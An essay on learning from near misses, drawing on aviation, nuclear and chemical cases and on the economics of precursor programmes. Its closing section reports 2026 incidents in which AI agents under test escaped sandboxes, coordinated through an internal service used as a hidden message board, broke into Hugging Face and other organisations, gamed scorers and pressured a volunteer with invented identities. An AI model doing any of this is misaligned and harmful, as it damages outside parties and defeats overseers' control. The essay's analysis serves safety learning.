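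Corcoran argues that serious accidents without precursors are rare, and that those that seem to come without warning had precursors nobody recognised. Even if he is right, his claim covers only cases where an accident happened. It is also hard to test, because an investigator who finds no precursor can always say that one went unrecognised.

To count the near misses that were not followed by accidents, someone has to record near misses before knowing what will follow. The NRC's precursor programme comes close to this because it uses reports that plant owners had to file whatever the outcome.

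The 792 include plants that had a near miss, repaired the fault and so avoided an accident, along with plants that were never in danger. We usually can't tell the two apart, but in a few cases the investigators left enough evidence to try.

### Eastwind Flight 517

On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, a Boeing 737 with 53 people aboard, was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, in calm weather. The captain was flying by hand, with his feet on the pedals that control the rudder, the panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. He felt a bump on the right pedal at about 5,000 feet, and at about 4,000 feet the aircraft swung sharply to the right and began to roll.

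He pushed hard on the left pedal, turned the control wheel to the left and increased the power of the right engine. The pedal felt stiffer than normal, and the aircraft still tended to roll. The crew switched off the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. Several seconds later, about 12 seconds after the trouble began, the aircraft was flying normally again, and they landed safely.

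Two other 737s had crashed after sudden rolls. United Airlines Flight 585 crashed near Colorado Springs in March 1991, killing all 25 people aboard, and USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) covers all three events. The agency had closed its first inquiry into the United crash in 1992 without establishing a cause, though it thought a control fault or a violent mountain wind could have been responsible.

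#### What the near miss added

After the Eastwind incident, investigators had an undamaged aircraft and a captain who could tell them which pedal he had pushed. Two weeks later they took him up in the same aircraft and reproduced several rudder movements. He said one of the larger ones was "more like it", but that the rudder had felt stiffer and less effective during the incident.

The flight recorder had not measured the rudder's position, but the NTSB calculated from the aircraft's movements that the rudder must have turned 6 to 6.5 degrees to the right. The yaw damper was badly adjusted and its wiring was worn, but it could have turned the rudder by about 4 degrees at most. A hard push on the right pedal would have turned it about 9 degrees. If a fault had reversed the rudder, so that it moved right while the captain pushed left, it would have stopped at about 6.5 degrees, because the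 fault and a leaking valve would have reduced the force moving it.

Tests that autumn showed how a rudder could reverse. Hydraulic fluid moves the rudder, and a valve with two slides, one inside the other, controls the fluid. In October 1996 the NTSB exposed the USAir aircraft's rudder unit to an extreme difference in temperature, and the outer slide jammed. Boeing's engineers noticed in the data that the valve had responded slowly and erratically. They found that if the outer slide was jammed far enough off centre, a hard push on the pedal bent the linkage inside the unit. The inner slide moved too far, and the rudder went the opposite way to the pedal.

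The NTSB compared three units. According to NTSB Reports (1996), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, a new unit stalled or reversed when the outer slide jammed at 38 per cent of its travel in one direction. The USAir unit did so at only 12 per cent and the Eastwind unit at only 17 per cent.

The Eastwind crew survived largely because they were flying fast enough for the controls on the wings to overpower the rudder. The captain may also have eased his foot off the left pedal when he reached up to switch off the yaw damper. That would have ended the reversal, whereas pushing harder would have kept it going.

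#### The dispute with Boeing

Boeing proposed instead that a yaw damper fault had suddenly cleared, swinging the nose to the left, and that the captain had responded with the right pedal. The NTSB objected that, for this to be true, he would have had to react almost instantly, press the right pedal lightly, and later wrongly remember standing on the left one. The first officer also remembered seeing him push hard on the left pedal.

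A better flight recorder could have settled the argument. In February 1995 the NTSB had urged the FAA to require every 737 to record rudder and pedal positions by the end of that year. The FAA said that such a fast schedule would ground aircraft and cost too much. In July 1996 the NTSB wrote that, in slightly different circumstances, the Eastwind flight could have been a third fatal crash without enough data to explain it.

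Nobody found physical evidence of a jam in any of the three aircraft, and the laboratory jam required temperatures that airliners do not normally meet. The NTSB therefore called a reversal only the most likely cause of all three events. Its case is persuasive mainly because the Eastwind evidence fits a reversal better than the alternatives.

#### The earlier warnings and the remedies

The Eastwind incident had its own precursors. The same captain had felt taps on that aircraft's rudder pedal on 14 May, and crews reported two more rudder problems in June. Mechanics replaced parts, and a test flight on the morning of the incident went well. The United aircraft had two reports of unexpected rudder movement in the week before it crashed, and mechanics had replaced parts on it too.

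In July 1992 a United captain in Chicago, checking his controls before take-off, found that a rudder pedal would not move all the way. Tests showed that the rudder's control valve could reverse if its two slides jammed together. The NTSB recommended changes, and in January 1994 the FAA ordered repeated tests of the valve and its eventual replacement with a redesigned one. But the reversal that probably brought down USAir 427 began when the outer slide jammed against its housing. The Chicago event would have a "yes" at every step in the table above, but the claim that it could have prevented the USAir crash would be weak unless the investigators had looked for other ways the valve could jam.

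After the Eastwind incident, the FAA required a new emergency procedure for pilots, and in June 1997 it ordered airlines to fit a redesigned valve within two years. The NTSB expected the valve to prevent rudder reversals but worried about other rudder faults. The FAA (2002) later agreed that the design was still unsafe and ordered a new rudder control system. Boeing disagreed, citing 116 million flight hours and a low accident rate, though it was already working on the new system. Airlines had until November 2008 to install it. According to FlightGlobal, the order affected about 2,000 aircraft in the United States and up to 2,500 elsewhere.

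#### How much it prevented

The NTSB investigated the incident so thoroughly because 157 people had already died in the two crashes, and the valve that jammed in the laboratory came from one of the crashed planes. The near miss therefore did not lead to the redesign on its own. It gave investigators a pilot's account of a rudder that did not move as he commanded, which they could not get from the wreckage.

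One airline-industry comment on the 2002 order pointed out that there had been no uncommanded rudder movements since the earlier changes. This proves little. In March 1999 the NTSB put the 737's record at 92 million flight hours, which makes two crashes about one per 46 million hours. Boeing's figure in 2002 was 24 million hours higher. If the crash rate had not changed at all, the chance of no such crash in those hours would still have been

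e^(−24/46) ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. By the rule of three, the fleet would need about 138 million hours without a crash of this kind to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. The stronger evidence is mechanical, because the redesigned valve removes the path by which the tested one reversed. Many thousands of flights a day had used the old design, so the redesign may well have prevented another crash.

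### The flood at Blayais

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes of the Blayais nuclear plant, near Bordeaux. The water flooded underground rooms and disabled some of the reactors' cooling and emergency pumps. The storm also cut some of the plant's connections to the grid. Enough equipment kept working to cool the reactors, and the plant released no dangerous radiation.

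The plant's owner, Électricité de France, already knew that the dykes needed to be higher but had postponed the work. After the flood it raised them and, under the regulator's supervision, reviewed flood protection at its other nuclear sites, including those on rivers that no Atlantic storm could reach. It considered combinations such as a high tide with a storm surge, and sealed openings through which water could reach safety equipment. Babcock and Wilcox, by contrast, failed to apply the lessons of Davis-Besse to its other reactors.

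It is harder to show that this work prevented an accident. No flood has melted a French reactor core since 1999, but none had before then either. Suppose five sites had each faced a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a flood severe enough to damage a core. Over 25 years, the chance of no such accident would have been 88 per cent even without the new defences. A flood that rose above the old defences and stopped at the new ones would be much better evidence.

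In 2011, a tsunami knocked out emergency power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The accident confirmed how dangerous flooded safety equipment can be, but it does not show that a similar flood would have reached a French plant. The safest conclusion is that the work after Blayais removed a proven weakness and so reduced a risk of unknown size.

### Three theories of missed warnings

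In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), a study based on official inquiries, the British sociologist Barry Turner argued that a disaster usually follows a long "incubation period", in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard build up without anyone putting them together. The information may be scattered between departments, a more obvious problem may take up everyone's attention, or people may dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. The National Academy of Engineering cites two examples from the later edition, written with Nick Pidgeon, in which outsiders had foreseen the danger: a landslide of mine waste that killed 144 people and a crash at a railway crossing that killed 11.

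Bhopal fits Turner's account best, with its scattered leaks, a survey that stayed in West Virginia and a journalist the authorities ignored. The Potomac collision fits less well, because the controllers had connected the warnings but could not get a decision. Turner also worked backwards from disasters, so his evidence has the same gap as the table of accidents. Most organisations have unexplained problems at any time, and an incubation period is easy to recognise only after it has ended.

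The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about learning from near misses. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding new ways for failures to combine. If he is right, studying the last near miss offers limited protection, because the next accident will come from a different combination of failures.

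Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example, but its core events, a stuck valve and a misleading water level, had already occurred at Davis-Besse. The 737's rudder valve supports him better, because its second slide, which was meant to keep the valve working if the other jammed, created a way for the rudder to reverse. Perrow did not think that every accident was of this type, and the overfilled tower at Texas City can be explained without his theory. However, the table of accidents cannot refute him, because it includes only accidents that had similar earlier events, and an accident caused by a truly new combination would have had none.

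In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested such ideas on false alarms and accidents involving US nuclear weapons, and found that the military often learned badly from close calls. Secrecy kept accounts from people who could have used them, and people who might be blamed had reasons to play events down. People could also take a close call as proof that the safeguards worked, as NASA did before the Challenger accident when it treated an O-ring that had only partly eroded as evidence of a safety margin. The claim that managers at the Washington tower discouraged reports is an example of people protecting themselves from blame.

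### The reply from supporters of high-reliability organisations

Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work with fewer accidents than expected, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. They call these high-reliability organisations. According to the National Academy of Engineering, their staff are thought to be alert to small errors and able to report them easily to people with authority.

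Supporters can answer Perrow that a crew does not have to predict a particular combination of failures if it is trained to stop when readings disagree. That habit would have been enough on the Deepwater Horizon. They can answer Sagan that poor learning is not inevitable. The Millstone nuclear plant, for example, became notorious in 1996 for intimidating or dismissing staff who raised safety concerns, and the NRC would not let its reactors restart until the owner showed they were safe. A new chief executive, Bruce Kenyon, replaced senior managers whose peers rated them poorly, created forums where staff could raise concerns, and had outside consultants check the changes. The Academy credits him with a real transformation, though the threat of staying closed must have helped.

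There is a selection problem here too, because researchers chose these organisations for their good records, which may be partly due to luck. Air traffic control was one of their standard examples, but controllers' warnings about the Potomac crossing led to no changes. The Academy also quotes a warning from Gene Rochlin, who helped develop the theory, that "the search for safety is not just a hunt for errors". A correction can add a new danger, as the NRC found when it told operators to keep the injection pumps running.

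Eastwind shows the limits of alertness inside one organisation. Its crews reported the bumps, its mechanics replaced parts, and a week before the incident the company told all its pilots to report any unexplained swing of the nose. It still put the aircraft back into service with a dangerous fault. Investigators needed a valve from another airline's wreckage, the manufacturer's engineers and a laboratory to find the probable cause.

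## Whether investigating near misses costs less than accidents

Few companies could afford an investigation like Eastwind's for every near miss, but supporters of near-miss programmes argue that accidents cost far more. *Gains getting near misses reported*, a paper written for the chemical industry, calls learning from near misses "much, much cheaper than learning from accidents".

The argument has four premises:

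1. Near misses are much more frequent than major accidents.
2. They share causes with major accidents.
3. Investigating them makes a major accident less likely.
4. The saving is greater than the cost.

Near misses are frequent, but only some share causes with disasters, and there is little evidence that investigating them lowers the risk of disaster. Whether an investigation programme saves more than it costs therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the plant is and how well its staff choose which near misses to investigate.

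### The accident triangles

In 1931 the American safety specialist Herbert Heinrich published a ratio that safety managers still use. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he worked with about 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents in which nobody was hurt. Those 300 accidents had damaged property, so they were not quite near misses.

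Frank Bird's triangle of 1969 added a layer for near misses. It has 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Bird took the injury and damage figures from companies' accident reports and the near-miss figure from interviews with workers. *Gains getting near misses reported* gives another ratio, of about 100 near misses and 10,000 errors and failures for each accident. It also says that many companies receive fewer than one near-miss report per accident. If both statements are right, staff at those companies report fewer than 1 in 100 of their near misses.

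Heinrich's numbers have a weak basis. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports the safety specialist Fred Manuele's objections that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that his original files no longer exist. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a study of the mining industry, notes that researchers have struggled to reproduce the triangle, partly because nobody knows whether Heinrich's data came from one business or a whole industry. Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) opens by observing that a false belief is hard to remove once people have built it into their practice.

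The exact ratio matters little if the point is only that near misses are common. Heinrich's claim that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes is more important and more doubtful. He attributed 88 per cent of accidents to people's unsafe acts and 10 per cent to unsafe machines. An investigator who expects to find a careless worker may stop looking after finding one, as BP's investigators did when they examined a release at Texas City seven months before the explosion.

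### Minor injuries and major disasters

A ratio between small and large accidents can be accurate even if the two have unrelated causes. Suppose most minor injuries at a refinery come from slips and hand tools. Better boots and gloves might halve those injuries and make the refinery's accident triangle look much better, but they wouldn't make its towers any less likely to overfill.

Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP had considerably reduced injuries to its staff. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken this as a sign that its US refineries were also managing the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia also had an excellent safety record before explosions there killed two people in 1998.

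Two disasters at plants with good injury records don't show that such records are useless, because nobody writes reports about the safe plants with good records. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) avoided this problem by starting from all the US sites required to report on their stocks of dangerous chemicals. For 1,086 of these sites, accident reports for 1996 to 2000 could be matched with records of everyday workplace injuries and illnesses.

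Sites that reported a chemical accident with major property damage, an evacuation, environmental damage or a death had fewer everyday injuries and illnesses than other sites, at 2.62 per 100 workers a year compared with 3.46. The amount and danger of the chemicals on each site may explain the difference. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and much larger stocks. After the researchers allowed for these chemical hazards, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and serious chemical accidents. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year may have had more chemical accidents that hurt someone, but this could have been chance.

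The study cannot rule out a moderate link, because only 53 of the sites had an accident in the more serious group. It also examined injuries rather than near misses. An overfilled tower that hurts nobody does not appear in a company's injury statistics, although the Texas City explosion also began with an overfilled tower. The second premise therefore holds for near misses that could have become a major accident through the same sequence of events, but not for most of the events at the bottom of the triangles.

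### Whether investigation lowers the risk

Aviation is a good place to look for an effect of learning from near misses, since airlines have collected data on them for decades. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines whether US airlines could still become safer this way. The risk had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers, and accidents had become too rare for airlines to learn much from them.

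According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. For example, Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines gave more attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before, than to events that had not yet caused one, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

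This is some support for the third premise, but the effect was missing where airlines had the most to learn from near misses. An airline already knows from past accidents that ice is dangerous. Records like these also cannot fully separate an airline's own learning from other influences, such as closer regulatory attention after a frightening event.

In the chemical industry, much of the evidence comes from companies' own experience. *The Importance of Near Miss Reporting to Further Improve Safety Performance* (1998), by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, discusses several examples, the best known from the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro, where injuries fell as near-miss reports rose. The reports may have helped, but managers who start to take safety seriously usually encourage reporting and also buy better equipment, improve training and replace poor supervisors. Those changes would reduce injuries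 even if nobody read the reports. The result is also weak evidence about explosions, because the outcome measured was injuries.

*Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), by Phimister and colleagues, draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. The researchers used the interviews to divide near-miss management into seven stages. Interviews can show where a programme fails, but they cannot measure how many accidents it prevented. In *Learning from Workers’ Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management* (2020), Haas, Demich and McGuire observed that most companies require near-miss reports, although it is unclear what value, if any, the reports have. They work for the US government's workplace safety research institute, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

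Hospitals offer a better chance of measuring an effect because harm is much more frequent there. The National Academy of Engineering cites an estimate of one million serious medication errors a year in hospitals. It also reports that software which checks prescriptions as doctors enter them has greatly reduced the harm from drugs. For example, the software warns a doctor who orders penicillin for an allergic patient before anyone gives the drug. But this software blocks errors that people already understand, so its success does not show that investigating near misses would find new ones. Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015), in *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety*, considered near misses an underused resource in health care because staff report too few and have no clear definition of them.

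A programme could also do harm if staff count near misses but never examine them. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013) warns the chemical industry of the false comfort that Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments. A monthly tally of events that ended well could easily add to that false comfort.

### Why one plant cannot test its own programme

A plant usually has too few accidents for its manager to tell whether a programme works. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, counted 1,970 chemical accidents at 15,430 US sites over five years. The average site therefore had 0.026 accidents a year, or one in about 40 years, compared with about three ordinary injuries a year.

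At that rate, a plant would have a 77 per cent chance of going ten years without a chemical accident if its programme had no effect, and an 88 per cent chance if the programme halved the risk. Ten years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that the programme worked.

A regulator could test whether near-miss investigation prevents accidents by introducing it at some plants several years before others, in random order, and comparing their accident rates. Random order matters because plants that volunteer probably have the managers who already care most about safety. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the average rate, each group would need about 1,800 plant-years, for example 360 plants for five years. That is possible in a country with more than 15,000 such sites. But for disasters expected once every 500 years at each plant, each group would need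 about 23,500 plant-years, so researchers would have to study smaller accidents and assume that the same measures prevent both.

Rosenthal and his colleagues proposed a cheaper design, in which researchers compare the safety management of plants that had accidents with that of similar plants that did not. The comparison can identify practices associated with fewer accidents, but the plants may differ in other ways.

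The record of broader safety rules is a reason for caution about predicted benefits. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on managing dangerous chemical processes. It expected the rule to cut the risk by 80 per cent in its sixth to tenth years and to prevent 264 deaths a year. However, Rosenthal and colleagues report that accidents and injuries at US sites showed no significant trend from 1995 to 1999, and that the number of major accidents in Europe stayed roughly constant under similar rules.

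They suspect that many companies never put effective safety management in place. This is plausible, but supporters of any rule with disappointing results could say the same. The US data also ended soon after the start of the period covered by OSHA's forecast. Elliott and colleagues mention that later reports, filed in 2004 and 2005, showed a significant fall in injuries from chemical accidents. None of this isolates the effect of near-miss investigation, which is only one part of managing a dangerous process.

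### The break-even rule

Even without a reliable estimate of the benefit, it is possible to calculate how large the benefit would have to be. A programme pays for itself if

C < Δp × L

where C is its yearly cost, Δp is the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. A programme that costs $2 million a year and is meant to prevent a $1 billion accident has to lower the chance by

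2 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.002

or one in 500 a year.

That sounds easy, but it depends on how likely the accident was to begin with:

| Yearly chance of the accident without the programme | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 20 per cent |
| 1 in 500 | 100 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | Cannot break even |

In the last row of the table, preventing the accident completely would save an average of only $1 million a year. But a company with 20 such plants has a combined risk of about 1 in 50 a year, so one programme serving all of them for $2 million would cover its cost if it removed only 10 per cent of that risk. Sharing lessons between plants therefore makes a programme more useful and also cheaper relative to the risk. A programme may also prevent smaller accidents and interruptions to production, which the table leaves out.

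A loss of $1 billion is realistic for a very bad industrial accident. Rosenthal and his colleagues put the losses at over $1 billion for the 1989 explosion at Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 people, and over $1.3 billion for Longford. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. Union Carbide settled the Indian government's claims over Bhopal for $470 million in 1989, and BP puts its Deepwater Horizon costs at about $65 billion. If a blowout would cost $65 billion, a $2 million programme would break even by lowering the yearly chance of one by 1 in 32,500.

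These were among the worst accidents in their industries, so a typical plant should not expect losses on that scale. Comparing the cost of one investigation with the cost of the accident that followed would also be misleading, because a company has to pay for the whole programme, including the work on events that would never have led to an accident. The analysis of the Davis-Besse event took a few engineers some of their working time, and Shell finished investigating the Sedco 711 incident in about five weeks. Both cost very little compared with the later accidents, but nobody in 1977 or 2009 could have known to pay for only the investigations that would matter.

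### False alarms, triage and remedies

New Energy World, an energy industry magazine, reports that an organisation with 3,000 staff may collect between 2,000 and 10,000 near-miss reports a year. Tony Gower-Jones, a Tripod Foundation board member with long experience in oil, gas and rail, says most of these reports have little or no value on their own. They might record, for example, that someone entered a work area without protective equipment or left a gate open. He thinks a company should not expect to learn much from investigating a single report of this kind.

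Suppose a company receives 5,000 reports a year and spends an hour sorting each, at $100 an hour. The sorting costs $500,000. If the company then investigates the 100 most worrying events at $15,000 each, the total is $2 million, the same as in the earlier example. Investigating all 5,000 to the same standard would cost $75 million a year, and the company would have to prevent a $1 billion accident about every 13 years to break even. Sorting the reports well therefore matters more to the economics than collecting more of them.

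Staff can sort near misses by the conditional probability of an accident. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 billion accident, its expected loss is $100,000 each time it happens, so a $15,000 investigation is worthwhile if it prevents a single recurrence. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $1,000, and the investigation would have to prevent more than 15 recurrences to be worthwhile. But staff have to estimate these probabilities before the investigation, when they know least. At Davis-Besse in 2000, a score based on the faults known at the time would have ranked the rust deposits close to the bottom.

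False alarms cost more when they lead to unnecessary changes, because investigating an event is often cheap compared with fixing what the investigators find. The flare project that Amoco dropped in 1993 would have cost $400 million across the Texas City refinery, or $20 million a year over 20 years, ignoring interest. To pay for itself, it would have had to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. The refinery might have been dangerous enough to justify this, but the decision was much harder than whether to investigate an overfilled tower. Other fixes would have cost very little. Babcock and Wilcox could have sent its customers a new instruction, and Transocean needed only to forward an email.

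The case for investigating is therefore stronger than the case for accepting every recommendation. An investigation gives managers information, and they can still reject a remedy that costs too much. But if they would reject every remedy anyway, the investigation is a waste of money.

### What companies and researchers know about the cost

In 2004 the National Academy of Engineering's committee knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of programmes that study precursors, but it said it "firmly believes" that such programmes can be, and often are, worth the money. Its main reason was that a near miss costs little or nothing directly, while an accident brings medical bills, damaged equipment, lost production, legal costs and low morale. The committee also argued that disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed that spending on safety was still far from the point of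 diminishing returns.

The claim that investigating a near miss costs less than an accident is reasonable, although the near miss itself can be expensive, as it was on the rig Sedco 711. Recent disasters are weaker evidence for near-miss programmes. A disaster shows that some risk remained, but not that a near-miss programme would have removed it at a reasonable cost. NASA, for example, had recorded and studied foam loss many times before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

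The committee recognised the gap and called for research to measure how much precursor programmes reduce risk and to compare voluntary reporting with mandatory reporting. It also advised organisations to audit their own programmes for cost as well as safety, which could at least show what companies spend. *Can we use near-miss reports for accident prevention?*, a study of the Danish offshore industry, reports that oil and gas companies use many resources to register and analyse near misses. That makes it more important to find out how many accidents this work prevents, which is still unknown.

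The utility that ran Three Mile Island judged in 1978 that a better programme for screening outside reports would not be cost effective. The accident alone does not prove that judgement wrong. To break even, a $100,000 programme to prevent a $1 billion accident would have needed to lower the yearly chance of one by only 1 in 10,000. The first precursor study, published after the accident, estimated at least 1.7 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. If that was even roughly right, the programme would have paid for itself by cutting the risk at a single reactor by about 6 per cent.

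### Why a company may still decline

A programme can be worthwhile for society and still lose money for the company that pays for it. Most of the people who died at Bhopal did not work for Union Carbide, and no settlement could make up for what they and their families lost. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage but the company would bear only $200 million of it, a programme costing $2 million a year must lower the yearly chance of an accident by 0.01 to pay for itself. That is five times the reduction needed if the company bore the whole loss. A programme that lowered the chance by 0.005 would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year, of which the company would have borne only $1 million.

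As Elliott and his colleagues point out, a fall in everyday injuries soon reduces what a company pays in compensation to workers. The saving from preventing an explosion is invisible, and even without the safety work, the explosion might not have happened during a manager's career. Managers with limited budgets therefore have a reason to spend them on preventing slips and cuts, even where the tanks pose the greater danger.

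Written reports can also create legal risk. According to the National Academy of Engineering, US courts often allow lawyers to obtain reports that a company wrote before an accident and use them as evidence. Christopher Hart, then a safety official at the Federal Aviation Administration, listed fear of criminal prosecution, publicity and civil lawsuits among the obstacles to reporting.

This risk is especially awkward for a company that sorts its reports sensibly, because it leaves most of them without a full investigation (4,900 of the 5,000 in the earlier example). After an accident, a lawyer needs to find only one of these that resembles what happened, and hindsight bias may lead a court to see it as an unmistakable warning. But refusing to collect reports is not a reliable defence, because engineers write down their worries anyway. Babcock and Wilcox had no formal report on Dunn's concern,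 but investigators found his memos and Hallman's.

The committee suggested several ways to change these incentives. Insurers could charge less to companies that use precursor information systematically, and independent inspectors could check that the programmes are real. A discount of $1 million a year would cover half the cost of the programme in the example, whether or not the company ever had an accident. Legislators could also protect reports from use in court. This would encourage companies to write things down, but it could also deprive injured people of evidence that a company had ignored a known danger. A narrower law could protect only reports that the company acted on within a set time.

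Some chemical companies share accounts of accidents and near misses through a database run by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The center removes names before sharing the accounts, which lowers the legal and commercial risk of taking part. But the committee warned that companies sometimes remove so many essential facts before submitting information that recipients can do little with it.

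## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. AI developers can log every step an agent takes, so they can keep a much fuller record of near misses than a chemical company can. In 2026, agents that several organisations were testing broke into computers belonging to outsiders. Some of the evidence was in the logs for months before anyone looked at it.

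The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered the platform's systems in July during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents misbehave in similar ways in May and June.

### The events and who noticed them

In a hacking test, the tester asks an agent to break into a practice target. The agent usually runs without the public version's safeguards, so that the test measures the model's full ability. Such a test is safe only if the agent cannot harm anything real.

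The dates below come mainly from three publications by the developers: OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic's longer assessment of 9 September.

| Event in 2026 | When noticed, and by whom | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | August, by Anthropic in old logs | By 9 September | 9 September |
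| April onwards: three other Claude models break into three organisations | 23–24 July, by Anthropic in old logs | 27 July (Anthropic had reached two of the three by 30 July) | 30 July |
| 26 May: OpenAI agents in training reach the internet without permission | About 26 May, by an internal team | – | August |
| 26 June: OpenAI agents take over an internal service | 27 June and 5 July, by OpenAI's monitoring | 6 July (the software's maker) | August |
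| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 19–20 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online in a British government test | UK AI Security Institute | – | 4 August |
| Meta's models hack real systems in tests before release | – | – | In the weeks after the July attack |
| 20 October: agents try to break into the research organisation Epoch AI | Epoch AI's staff, from the traffic | Noticed it themselves | In the press after 2 November |

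Most of these incidents had victims, so they were not near misses. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and took passwords and four private code repositories. One Claude model got into a real company's database after mistaking the company for a fictional target with the same name. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also treats the Claude break-ins as harm that had already happened.

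In the British case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, according to the institute's account quoted in Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026). We know Meta's case only in outline, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Victims did not reliably detect the intrusions. Hugging Face discovered its intruder before OpenAI did, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

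### What OpenAI knew before July

On 8 May an agent in training needed files from the internet, but OpenAI had blocked internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent left a note in the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

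On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents that were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff advised that the test did not have to stop. By then the agents had controlled the service for a day. It crashed on 4 July, and responders investigating the crash discovered the takeover, shut the service down and fixed the flaw that had allowed it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day agents reached the internet again, and they later used another flaw in the same software to get out and attack Hugging Face.

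OpenAI had noticed the precursors and analysed part of what they meant. Its responders understood the software flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that agents were working together, although an internal team had seen the message board six weeks earlier. Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock and Wilcox also stayed with people who could not resolve the issue.

The staff on call had some excuse for not responding sooner, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe its surroundings and an alarm about probing could easily have been false. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

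Stopping the test on 27 June, and keeping it stopped until someone had explained the message board, would almost certainly have prevented the July attack. The attack came two weeks later, from test runs that OpenAI launched after restarting the test. OpenAI had repaired the flaw, but the repair did not prevent the attack. Similarly, the FAA dealt with one way the Boeing 737's rudder valve could jam but left another.

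Delay in correcting an AI near miss may also make the next one more likely, a risk that the industrial cases lack. A stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not make the valve at Three Mile Island more likely to stick. But the research model that led the July attack was in training while agents had the message board and the internet access. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the model's training runs, and that the model had sometimes earned a reward for it.

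Researchers already knew about the general behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, had analysed 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI systems in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. About 25 of them involved deception. METR also found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. These findings were a good reason to take the events of May seriously, but OpenAI could not have learned from them which of its services was vulnerable.

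### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another independent group, to spend six days on its premises studying the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

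Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they could produce the right answers without doing the work. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, although METR believes OpenAI never built that check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions. If METR is right, securing the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

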